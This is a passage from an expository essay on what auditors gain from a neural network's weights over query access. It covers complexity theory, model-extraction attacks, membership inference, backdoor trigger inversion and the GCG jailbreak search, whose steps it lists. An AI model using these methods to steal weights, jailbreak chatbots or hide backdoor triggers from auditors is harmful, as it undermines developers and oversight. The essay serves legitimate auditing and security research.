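If the sensitivity is s, the random entry is sensitive with probability s/2^n, so a single run detects a satisfiable circuit with probability at least s/2^(n+1). A few repetitions are enough when s is close to 2^n. If s is only 2^(cn), the probability is tiny, and Impagliazzo and colleagues increase it with an amplification method that turns a success probability of 2^(−δn) into 2^(−δ²n) each time it is applied. The construction needs a circuit for f* at every input length, so it yields a family of circuits rather than a single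 algorithm for all lengths.

Many natural properties meet the theorem's conditions. Whether a circuit outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs has sensitivity 2^n at every function. Any property that depends only on the number of inputs with output 1, such as whether a behaviour occurs on more than a thousand inputs, has sensitivity at least 2^n/2 at some function with a small circuit. Chapman and Williams (2021) note in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* that the hypothesis holds for these counting properties exactly when circuit satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits, provided that the reader and the examiner can both be polynomial-size circuit families.

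A simpler argument applies to the question of whether some circuit smaller than a given bound computes the same function as C. Suppose we AND C with a circuit for a random function of a few extra inputs. If C is unsatisfiable, the result always outputs 0, which takes almost no gates. If C is satisfiable, fixing its inputs to a solution leaves the random function, which almost certainly needs a large circuit. An efficient test for the size of the smallest equivalent circuit would therefore decide satisfiability.

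The theorem leaves two gaps. Impagliazzo and colleagues left open the conjecture that any property requiring exponentially many queries also has exponential sensitivity at some function. Hao Huang proved it in 2019, but his proof does not guarantee that this function has a small circuit. The theorem also covers only properties that require too many queries, and not those that a modest number of queries would determine but that take too much computing to work out from the answers. For an auditor with a realistic query budget, any advantage that the theorem links to circuit satisfiability therefore comes from information that the auditor's queries could not supply.

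### Readers too weak to run the code

No one yet knows how to prove the full hypothesis, but Chapman and Williams prove versions of it for less powerful readers. Their main example is a reader that is a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, whose AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Such circuits are fast, but they must be exponentially large to compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

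Suppose that a constant-depth reader could decide some property that a circuit C has and the all-zero function lacks. For any string y, write a new circuit that computes

D_y(x) = C(x) AND parity(y),

with y built in as constants. If y has an odd number of ones, D_y computes the same function as C. Otherwise it always outputs 0. The reader's answer about D_y therefore gives the parity of y. The description of D_y is also almost entirely fixed, because only the bits that spell out y ever change. Feeding this description to the reader would thus give a constant-depth circuit for parity, which is impossible. It follows that a constant-depth reader can decide no behavioural property at all, except for ones that depend only on the number of inputs.

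This supports the hypothesis less than it may seem to. By the same theorem, a constant-depth reader cannot decide from the code whether a circuit outputs 1 on the all-zero input, although a single query answers the question. The reader fails because it cannot run the circuit, so its failure does not show that the code is uninformative to a reader that can.

Chapman and Williams extend the argument to depth-two readers with majority gates (a simple kind of threshold gate) and to circuits only one layer deeper than their readers. In each case the circuits can compute something that the reader cannot. The argument does not cover polynomial-time readers, because they can run any circuit they receive. It does apply to nondeterministic circuits, which output 1 if some setting of extra, hidden inputs makes them do so, because running such a circuit can require solving a satisfiability problem. For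 these circuits, they prove that the hypothesis for polynomial-size readers holds exactly when some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits.

### Searching for something that must exist

Auditors often want to find an input, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Komargodski, Naor and Yogev (2017), in *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems*, study searches in which a solution always exists and is easy to check. In their leading example, from Ramsey theory, any graph with 2^(2n) vertices contains a set of n vertices in which either every pair is connected or no pair is. The graph is far too large to write down, but a small circuit can compute whether two given vertices are connected. Finding such a set takes at least on the order of 2^(n/2) queries in the worst case.

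If collision-resistant hash functions exist, having the circuit does not make this search efficient. Such functions shorten their input, so different inputs must sometimes give the same output, but nobody can feasibly find two that do. Komargodski and colleagues start with a smaller graph that contains no group of n vertices of either kind. They use a hash function to assign each vertex of the large graph to a vertex of the small one, and connect two vertices in the large graph whenever their assigned vertices are connected. Anyone who finds the required n vertices in the large graph has also found a collision, because two of them must share an assigned vertex. Otherwise the small graph would contain such a group too. The code is fully visible and not obfuscated.

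They also construct a search problem with the opposite outcome. Solving it with queries alone takes exponentially many, but a reader given any code for the function can find a solution in time polynomial in the code's length. This result needs no unproved assumption. But the number of queries is exponential only for functions whose code is exponentially long. If the code is short, an examiner with unlimited computing power needs a number of queries at most proportional to the length of the code times the length of the solution.

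Suppose the examiner lists every program of the right length and, for each input, takes the majority value of each output bit across these candidates. The resulting majority function must have a solution, since every function does. The examiner finds that solution by computation and queries the real function on the inputs it involves. If the outputs match those of the majority function, the search is over. If they don't, at least half of the candidates were wrong, and the examiner discards them and repeats the process. A description of b bits allows at most b such rounds.

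So if any polynomial number of queries is allowed, the code of a compact function gives only a computational advantage in searches of this kind. The number of queries can still be impractical. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights and a solution consisting of one input, the bound is 16 billion queries, which would take about 50 years at ten a second.

Searching for a backdoor trigger is different because most networks may not have one. The argument depends on every function having a solution, and Komargodski and colleagues show that the bound fails without this guarantee. With the secret-input program, for example, most candidates output 0 on any given input, so their majority function outputs 0 everywhere and has no solution for the examiner to try.

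### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many computer scientists assumed a firm limit on how much a reader could gain, even on simple formulas. Satisfiability takes linear time with two literals per clause but is NP-complete with three, where it is called 3-SAT. Impagliazzo and Paturi's Exponential Time Hypothesis (1999) was that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Under that hypothesis, a reader could have reduced the examiner's exponent by at most a constant factor.

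OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm found by AI. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its version without human input. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm on a formula with n variables, m clauses and at most k literals per clause, for any fixed k, as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

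Without reading the circuit, answering the same question still takes on the order of 2^n queries. Since log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent for reading the circuit eventually becomes an arbitrarily small fraction of the exponent for querying it. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, so it gives the exact frequency of an output that may be too rare to appear in any sample.

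Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of the method with a small example. The formula has three variables and the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight assignments satisfy it. The clauses share x₂, so multiplying separate counts for each clause would give the wrong total. The algorithm introduces a number T and replaces x₂ in the second clause by (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only x₃, so the formula splits into independent parts with three solutions and one solution, and the product is 3. From this value and the slope of the line, −2, the algorithm recovers the count of 5 at T = 0. Large formulas need polynomials of much higher degree, and the main difficulty is keeping the parts small while limiting the number of values and slopes to compute. The method relies on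 knowing which variables occur in which clauses, which the examiner does not know.

The gain is purely theoretical for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with the best proven bound tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. Dias and Lima find that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a running time below 2^n only once the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. No formula that fits in a computer comes near these thresholds, though better algorithms or tighter proofs might lower them.

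### Why large circuits do not benefit

Even with ideal constants, the new algorithm would not help an auditor with a large network because, as with a cipher, translating the network into a formula adds too many variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard translation, which adds one variable for the output of every gate. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, three short clauses force z to equal "x or y". A circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a formula with about n + s variables. The new algorithm beats trying all 2^n inputs by more than a constant factor in the exponent only if s grows more slowly than about n√(log n).

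Neural networks have far more gates than that. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15,600 bits, so trying every prompt takes about 2^15,600 runs. For a network with a billion weights, the formula has at least a billion variables, even assuming one gate per weight, which is a large underestimate. Dividing a billion by the square root of its natural logarithm gives an exponent of about 220 million.

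Even a logarithmic-factor increase in the number of variables cancels the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers graph problems whose solutions must be connected, and a natural translation of these uses on the order of n log n variables for n vertices. The method does, however, extend to some formulas with complicated clauses. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, obtains the same saving when each constraint is a circuit that reads at most n^(9/10) of the n variables and the constraints are not too dense. A network whose output depends on its whole input is a single constraint that reads every variable, so this result does not cover it.

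The Black-Box Hypothesis therefore remains open. It concerns polynomial time, and the new running time is far from polynomial even for 3-SAT. Brunner and colleagues note that the exponent is still n^(1−o(1)), which is consistent with a conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. In its equivalent form for 3-SAT, the conjecture is that no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. Another conjecture that has not been refuted is that, for formulas with clauses of unlimited length, no algorithm runs in time 2^((1−ε)n) multiplied by a polynomial in the number of clauses. If it is true, having such a formula cannot reduce the exponent of exhaustive search by any constant factor. The theorem of Impagliazzo and colleagues is not weakened either, because the refutation falls well short of a fast satisfiability test for circuits of size 2^o(n).

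For some questions about a circuit's behaviour, no algorithm that reads the circuit can be much faster than exhaustive search. One such question is whether the 2^n outputs of a circuit with n input bits, read as text, encode a satisfiable 3-SAT formula. Williams shows, without any unproved assumption, that no algorithm can answer this for all polynomial-size circuits in less than 2^n steps divided by some polynomial in n. Listing the outputs takes 2^n queries, so reading the circuit can save at most a polynomial factor over the time needed to list them.

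## What queries can recover about a network, and what they leave open

A direct way to find out what queries miss about a trained network is to try to rebuild its weights from its answers, which researchers call model extraction. Anyone who succeeds has a working copy and can compute gradients on it, so they can learn as much about the network's behaviour as someone who started with the weights. Researchers can do this for small networks.

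### How slope changes reveal the weights

Many networks are built from ReLU units (rectified linear units). Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one hidden layer of k such units computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_k·max(0, w_k·x + b_k) + c,

where w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, and a_j is its outgoing weight. As long as no unit switches on or off, f is linear. Its graph therefore consists of flat pieces joined along creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit's sum is exactly zero.

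Suppose one unit contributes 2·max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 5) to f. At the crease where this unit switches on, the slope of f rises by 6 in the direction of x₁ and by 2 in the direction of x₂. The other units contribute the same slope on both sides, so they cancel in the difference. The unit's incoming weights are therefore in the ratio 6 to 2, or 3 to 1. Any point on the crease, such as (1, 2), then gives the bias, because 3·1 + 1·2 − 5 = 0. To find a crease, the examiner compares the slopes at the two ends of a line segment and repeatedly halves the segment, keeping a half whose end slopes differ.

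Queries cannot determine the scale of a unit's weights, because 2·max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 5) and max(0, 6x₁ + 2x₂ − 10) make the same contribution to the output. The scale therefore doesn't affect behaviour, but the sign does. A unit contributing 2·max(0, −3x₁ − x₂ + 5) has the same crease and the same change of slope, but it is on where the original is off. If the layer has no more units than inputs, the examiner can usually find the sign by changing one unit's weighted sum while holding the others fixed, and seeing on which side of the crease the output responds.

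In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended this idea to deeper networks by recovering one layer at a time. They copied a digit-recognition network with 128 hidden units and 100,480 weights in under an hour, using about three million queries, or roughly 30 per weight. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input. Copying a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 weights took about 370,000 queries, and the worst-case error was below 10⁻¹².

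The method was infeasible for wider networks because, in the general case, it had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which means 2^256 combinations for 256 units. The number of queries was modest, so the advantage of having the weights was computational.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) gives a better algorithm for finding each unit's sign, which determines which side of its threshold turns it on. The algorithm changes the input slightly in a direction that affects one unit much more than the others. The output tends to respond more strongly on the side where that unit is on, and a statistical comparison over about 200 inputs is usually enough to determine the sign. In a test on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights, the algorithm found all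 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The test covered only the signs, so it was not a complete extraction of the network.

### Different weights, same function

Even a perfect extraction returns only one of many networks that compute the same function. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list changes that no query can detect, including reordering units, deleting idle ones, merging two identical units, and rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions. They also cite Fefferman's 1994 proof that, for networks with smooth, S-shaped (sigmoid) units, perfect knowledge of the outputs determines the architecture and weights, except for trivial changes of this kind.

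ReLU networks can also differ in less obvious ways and still compute the same function. For example, the larger of two numbers p and q equals both p + max(0, q − p) and q + max(0, p − q). A ReLU network can compute either formula, because it can pass p along unchanged as max(0, p) − max(0, −p), where the two creases cancel, and can do the same for q. The two networks give identical outputs, but one contains a unit that is on when q is larger, and the other contains a unit that is on when p is larger.

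These examples are exceptions. The function that a typical small ReLU network computes determines nearly everything of interest about it. Reordering and rescaling the units would not hinder an auditor training a linear probe, since the probe could learn different coefficients.

### Rounded outputs, labels and samples

Extraction through slopes requires very precise answers. Carlini and colleagues assume that the examiner knows the architecture, can submit any list of numbers, and sees the full output of a network that computes with 64-bit numbers. Even then, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights can grow to 10⁻⁴ in the second and make the third impossible to recover, so their method has to refine each layer before starting the next.

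A developer could therefore try to prevent extraction by rounding the outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened one of its attacks, which still did far better than an attack that used only the predicted labels. Later methods made labels much more useful. If one image gets the label "dog" and another gets "car", an examiner can keep halving the distance between them, and each query locates the boundary more precisely. The precision comes from the choice of inputs, so the answers can be as coarse as a single word. The boundary bends wherever it meets a unit's crease.

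*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reported the first attack to recover an equivalent ReLU network from labels alone, with experiments on networks of up to 100,000 weights. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) says that attack takes exponential time, and credits later work with a version that needs only polynomial time and polynomially many queries. It also lists 2026 extensions to convolutional networks. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for recovering the signs from labels alone.

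The polynomial bounds depend on the examiner seeing every unit switch on or off. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), units that rarely switch become exponentially harder to observe as networks get deeper. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) used labels to recover networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, except for "dead and almost-dead neurons", which never or hardly ever switch. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

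This result is impressive for stealing a model but less reassuring for an auditor. A unit that switches on only for a backdoor's trigger is almost dead by design, and a copy without it would pass the same agreement test. The weights therefore provide information about such a unit that queries cannot recover within any realistic budget, for the same reason as with the secret-input program.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concludes that less precise outputs do not generally prevent extraction. It also attacks a defence that trains a network's units to have similar weights, which makes it harder to tell which observations belong to the same unit. However, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks rely on high precision and small or simple networks, and do not apply to the larger convolutional networks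 it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

Randomly sampled outputs are worse for the examiner than rounded ones. The error of an estimated probability shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so measuring a probability near one half with a standard error of one millionth takes about 250 billion samples. If the network accepts only words, the examiner can't make up for this by bisecting the input.

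### Recovering part of a language model

Language models combine most of these obstacles. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain that the methods for ReLU networks do not scale to language models, because language models take tokens as input, use other kinds of units, contain components such as attention, return outputs of limited precision and are far larger. The researchers still recovered the last layer of some commercial models.

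A language model's final layer multiplies a list of h activations by a matrix with one row for each token, which gives every token a score. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and h = 4,096 returns lists of 32,000 scores, but these lists all lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. After about 4,096 different prompts, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the examiner can find h by counting the lists that are not. The same lists also reveal the matrix, up to an unknown h × h transformation. If the model has the standard transformer design, queries cannot fully determine that transformation.

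Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, and found that their hidden dimensions (h) were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its entire last-layer matrix would cost under $2,000. Their method requires grey-box access. The interfaces returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct every token's score. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack.

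In an open model such as LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million of the seven billion weights, or 2%. In a test on GPT-2 Small, the attack found h to be 757, while the weights give 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of these dimensions. No analysis of the scores can reveal the others.

Theorists have begun to study the layers further in. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines a single attention head, the component that decides how much each position in the input contributes to the output. The head has a vector v of d weights and a d × d matrix W. For input vectors x₁, …, x_N, it outputs a weighted average of the numbers v·x₁, …, v·x_N, and W determines how much each number counts. If the input is a single vector, the output is v·x₁, so d queries reveal v. If the input is two vectors, the output lies between v·x₁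 and v·x₂, which are now known, and its position between them gives one linear equation for the entries of W. About d² queries, or a million for d = 1,000, are enough to solve for W. Approximate answers also suffice under mild conditions.

With several heads, queries no longer fully determine the weights. For example, if two heads have the same W, the output depends only on the sum of their vectors v, so queries cannot reveal how that sum is divided between them. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers the separate heads and, under further conditions, constructs an equivalent one-layer transformer. All these proofs assume that the examiner can submit arbitrary vectors, but users of a language model can submit only tokens.

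### Networks that are hard to learn from any queries

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) note that an efficient algorithm can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries. They prove that no efficient algorithm can do this for ReLU networks in general beyond some constant depth, provided that one of two standard problems in cryptography is hard. The result holds even though the examiner may query any point and only has to produce a function whose average squared error on random inputs is below a small constant.

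The proof puts a keyed pseudorandom function inside a network. The network rounds each input coordinate to a bit and applies the function to the bits, but outputs zero if any coordinate is too close to the rounding threshold. An examiner who knew the function's outputs on bits could compute the network's output at every other point without the key. The creases therefore reveal nothing about the key beyond what the function's outputs reveal.

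This is consistent with the successful extractions. Canales-Martínez and colleagues compare their attack to most attacks on ciphers, which are heuristics that can fail in unlucky cases. A network built to contain a cipher is such a case. The weights give a computational advantage there, as they do for the keyed function alone. Chen and colleagues leave open how shallow such a network can be.

### The algorithm inside

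An auditor may want to know how a network arrives at its answers as well as what they are. Whether queries can settle this depends on which inputs the auditor may send. Take two small networks that each decide whether exactly one of two bits is 1:

- One computes p + q − 2·max(0, p + q − 1), which counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two.
- The other computes max(0, p − q) + max(0, q − p), which is the difference between the bits.

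The two networks give the same output on all four pairs of bits, so an auditor who can send only bits cannot tell them apart. If the auditor can also send fractions, one query is enough, because at p = q = 0.5 the counting network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0.

A language model receives each token as a list of numbers. The network could process any other list of that length, but users can send only the lists that belong to tokens. Two models could therefore agree on every possible text and still use different algorithms, which would show up if someone fed them other lists. An auditor with the weights can do that, or can read the intermediate steps directly. As long as queries must consist of text, the weights can thus reveal things that queries cannot. This advantage may shrink or disappear if the interface accepts any list of numbers.

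### Was this record in the training data?

A network's outputs can provide evidence about what data it was trained on, though they do not strictly determine this either. Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular record, such as a patient's file or a news article, was in the training set. The most common clue is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the correct answer for that record. The loss is usually lower on records the network was trained on.

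Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the loss is the only clue an auditor needs. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to different weights θ. They assumed that each possible θ has a probability proportional to

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)),

where ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on the training record zᵢ, the sum runs over all training records, and the temperature T expresses how random the training is. Under this assumption, any two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

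To test a record z, the auditor compares how likely the observed weights are if z was in the training set with how likely they are if it was not. For any given set of other records, their contributions are the same in both cases and cancel out. The logarithm of the ratio is

s = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T,

where τ(z) is roughly the loss on z that is typical of networks trained without it. If half of the candidate records are members, the probability that z is one of them is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For instance, a loss that is lower than τ(z) by 2T gives a probability of 88%.

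The weights enter this formula only through the loss on z, which an auditor can compute from one query if the interface returns the probability of the correct answer. But the auditor also has to estimate τ(z), which the likelihood-ratio attack LiRA does by training many reference models, some with z and some without it, and comparing their losses with the target's.

### Why the loss is not enough

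Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reject the assumption about how likely each set of weights is in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* That assumption suits a training method that adds carefully chosen random noise and gradually reduces its steps to zero. Developers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of records and does not shrink its steps to zero.

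Near the end of training, the loss is shaped like a valley that is steep in some directions and flat in others. The slope keeps the weights closer to the bottom in the steep directions, but with stochastic gradient descent the random differences between batches are also largest in those directions. In the formula that Suri and colleagues use, these two effects nearly cancel when the steps are small and there is little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The weights then vary about equally in every direction, so their probability depends mainly on their distance from the bottom of the valley rather than on the loss. Two sets of weights with the same loss can be at quite different distances.

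Adding a record to the training data shifts the bottom of the valley slightly. The best test therefore has to ask whether the observed weights are closer to where the bottom would be with the record or without it. Leaving out weight decay, the resulting score is

ℓ/(1 + μ) − (1/η) · [ (1/n)·‖H⁻¹∇ℓ‖² + 2·(H⁻¹∇L₀)·(H⁻¹∇ℓ) ].

Here ℓ is the loss on the record, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and L₀ is the average loss on the other training records. n is the number of training records, η is the learning rate, and μ is the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of H estimates the distance to the minimum. The expression in square brackets is n times the difference between the two squared distances, and a higher score means the record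 is more likely to be a member of the training set.

Suri and colleagues call this the Inverse Hessian Attack. They compared it with a plain loss test and with LiRA on small models, setting each test's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. Random guessing would then find 1% of the members. The tests found the following percentages:

| Test | Purchase records | Odd or even digits | Clothing images |
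|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| LiRA (loss and reference models) | 4.70 | 2.77 | 2.98 |
| Inverse Hessian Attack | 13.69 | 2.61 | 4.06 |

The plain loss test was useless at this threshold. The Inverse Hessian Attack did much better than LiRA on purchase records, slightly better on clothing images and no better on digits. At a stricter threshold, where 0.1% of non-members were wrongly flagged, it found 7.52% of members in the purchase data, compared with 0.98% for LiRA.

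The comparison somewhat favors the Inverse Hessian Attack, because it uses every other record in the training set. Suri and colleagues therefore gave the same records to two tests that see only the loss. On a smaller version of the purchase data, they measured how often a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing. The Inverse Hessian Attack reached 79.1%, ordinary LiRA 76.7%, and the better of the two loss tests 73.7%. Access to the weights thus seems to help in itself, but much less than the purchase column in the table suggests.

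The attack is also fragile. When the attacker had only 90% of the other records, the share of members it found at the 0.1% threshold fell from 19% to 4%. On a deeper network, LiRA did better overall, scoring 84.3% against the attack's 69.1%, which rose to 76.8% after the researchers adjusted a setting in the Hessian calculation. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes too much computation for most models, and that they do not know how far the best possible black-box test falls short of the best white-box one.

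### Weights as a substitute for knowing the training process

A different white-box test needs less information about the training data and works on larger networks. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theorem about certain ReLU networks. Once these networks classify all their training data correctly, further training moves their weights toward a sum of gradients, one for each training record, each multiplied by a coefficient. Given a pool of candidate records, the auditor looks for the coefficients that best reproduce the weights, and treats a large coefficient as a sign that the record was in the training data.

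The pool has to contain at least a good part of the training set, but the auditor does not need to know how the network was trained. In a test on the CINIC-10 image dataset, with one false alarm allowed per 10,000 non-members, ImpMIA found 5.3% of members and LiRA found 2.3% when the auditor lacked details of the training process and the make-up of the pool. When the auditor had those details, LiRA found 7.6% and ImpMIA found 3.7%. In this experiment, access to the weights partly made up for lacking those details but was less useful than having them.

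Tests that use only a language model's generated text have done surprisingly well at detecting whether a given text was in its training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that such a test matches or beats leading white-box tests. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates word probabilities from sampled continuations. Across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, this method detected 42% of training-set members on average while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members.

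These results show that current white-box tests extract little from the weights of language models, but the weights may contain more. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the older argument as one reason to study only black-box attacks.

### When queries can supply the weights

An auditor without white-box access may still be able to run a test that needs the weights, by extracting them through queries. The digit classifier that Suri and colleagues tested is a logistic regression, which is essentially one weighted sum of 784 pixels. With precise outputs, 785 queries reveal all its weights and its bias. An auditor who also has the training records can then run the Inverse Hessian Attack on the copy, so white-box access no longer gives an advantage.

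No number of queries can reveal the original scale of a hidden unit's weights. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged, but it alters the distances that the attack measures. Someone who has the weights therefore has an advantage when evidence depends on that scale, though the advantage may be small in practice. Weight decay favours the scale at which a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares, so an auditor who knows that the developer used weight decay can make a good guess.

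For a large language model, the main obstacle is the number of queries required. A one-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits of information, while a billion 16-bit weights can hold 16 billion bits. If the weights are essentially arbitrary numbers, recovering them all takes at least a billion such answers, or more than three years at ten a second, even with a perfect method. Known methods need far more queries than this. Any real auditor therefore needs access to the weights to learn whatever they reveal about the training data beyond what the outputs show, but how much that is remains unknown.

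## Using gradients to find and measure rare behaviour

An auditor who suspects a rare behaviour can search for it directly instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. If small changes to an input make the behaviour more likely, the auditor can keep making such changes until it appears. A gradient shows which changes help, and finding it takes much less computation with the weights than without them. Access to a network's internals can also help an auditor estimate how often a behaviour would occur, even without finding an example.

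### The price of a gradient

Take a network that computes one number from d inputs, such as an image classifier's score for "stop sign". To measure its slopes with queries, an examiner sends the original input x and then d altered copies, each with one coordinate raised by a small amount h. The slope for coordinate i is approximately

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This takes d + 1 queries. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 coordinates, so one gradient takes 150,529 queries, or about four hours at ten a second.

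An auditor with the weights can get all the slopes from a single backward pass. The auditor first runs the network on x (the forward pass) and stores the activations. The backward pass then works from the output back to the input, one layer at a time. At each unit, it adds up the slopes of the units that this one feeds into, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and sets the result to zero if the unit is off. For example, when the unit 2·max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 5) from the previous section is on, multiplying its outgoing weight of 2 by its incoming weights of 3 and 1 gives slopes of 6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

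The backward pass uses each weight once, as the forward pass does, so it takes about as much computation, or about twice as much if it also computes slopes for the weights. A whole gradient therefore takes as much computation as two or three runs of the network, however many inputs the network has.

Both procedures give the same numbers, apart from rounding errors. Enough precise queries could supply any gradient, and having the weights only reduces the work. But if queries are limited, an audit may still be impossible without the weights. A search that needs a thousand gradients on images of this size would take about 150 million queries, or nearly six months at ten queries a second.

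### Searching for triggers in image classifiers

Auditors can use gradients to work backwards from a feared output to an input that causes it, a technique called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, looks for small patches that make an image classifier give every image the same label. The auditor needs some ordinary images but no information about the patch. For each label t, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and controls how strongly the pattern covers it. The stamped version of an image x is

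x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The method adjusts m and Δ to minimise

(average loss for label t on the stamped images) + λ · (sum of the values in m).

The first term shrinks as the classifier assigns a higher probability to label t for the stamped images, and the second shrinks as the patch gets smaller. The number λ sets the balance between them. One backward pass shows how to adjust every pixel of the mask and the pattern.

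A label is suspicious if the patch needed to make a classifier assign it is far smaller than the patches needed for other labels. Size matters because covering enough of an image will make any classifier give it any label. Since this is a comparison of behaviour, someone with only query access could also make it, given enough queries.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, tested the approach at scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams had to tell clean models from models with a backdoor, or trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

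A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In four rounds with image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, trigger inversion by a team from Purdue University achieved AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92. A team from Indiana University also used trigger inversion but scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds, so performance depends a good deal on the details of the search.

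Reese and colleagues note that these methods assume a small trigger that always looks the same. They can fail if several triggers lead to the same label, or if the trigger resembles ordinary image content. Training can also create triggers by accident, for instance when a classifier learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

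### Ranking a million token changes

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only give way to another token. Gradients are still useful because the model receives each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the backward pass gives a slope for each of them. Let g be the list of slopes at one position. Replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ then changes the loss by approximately

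(e′ − e)·g.

The loss here measures how improbable the target text is under the model. A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chatbots give forbidden answers, combines these estimates with real tests. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe its steps:

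1. Compute the gradient for every position in the current trigger.
2. For each position, list the k replacement tokens with the best estimates.
3. Pick a random sample of changes from these lists, run the model on each, make the change that gives the lowest loss, and return to step 1.

A trigger of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 20 × 49,999 = 999,980 different single-token changes. One backward pass ranks all of them, while testing them one at a time would take nearly 28 hours at ten queries a second. The search has to repeat the ranking after every change it makes.

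The ranking is only an estimate, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG tests a sample of the replacements before it picks one. If it tests 500 per round, using the gradient cuts a million queries to about 500 runs of the model, roughly a 2,000-fold reduction.

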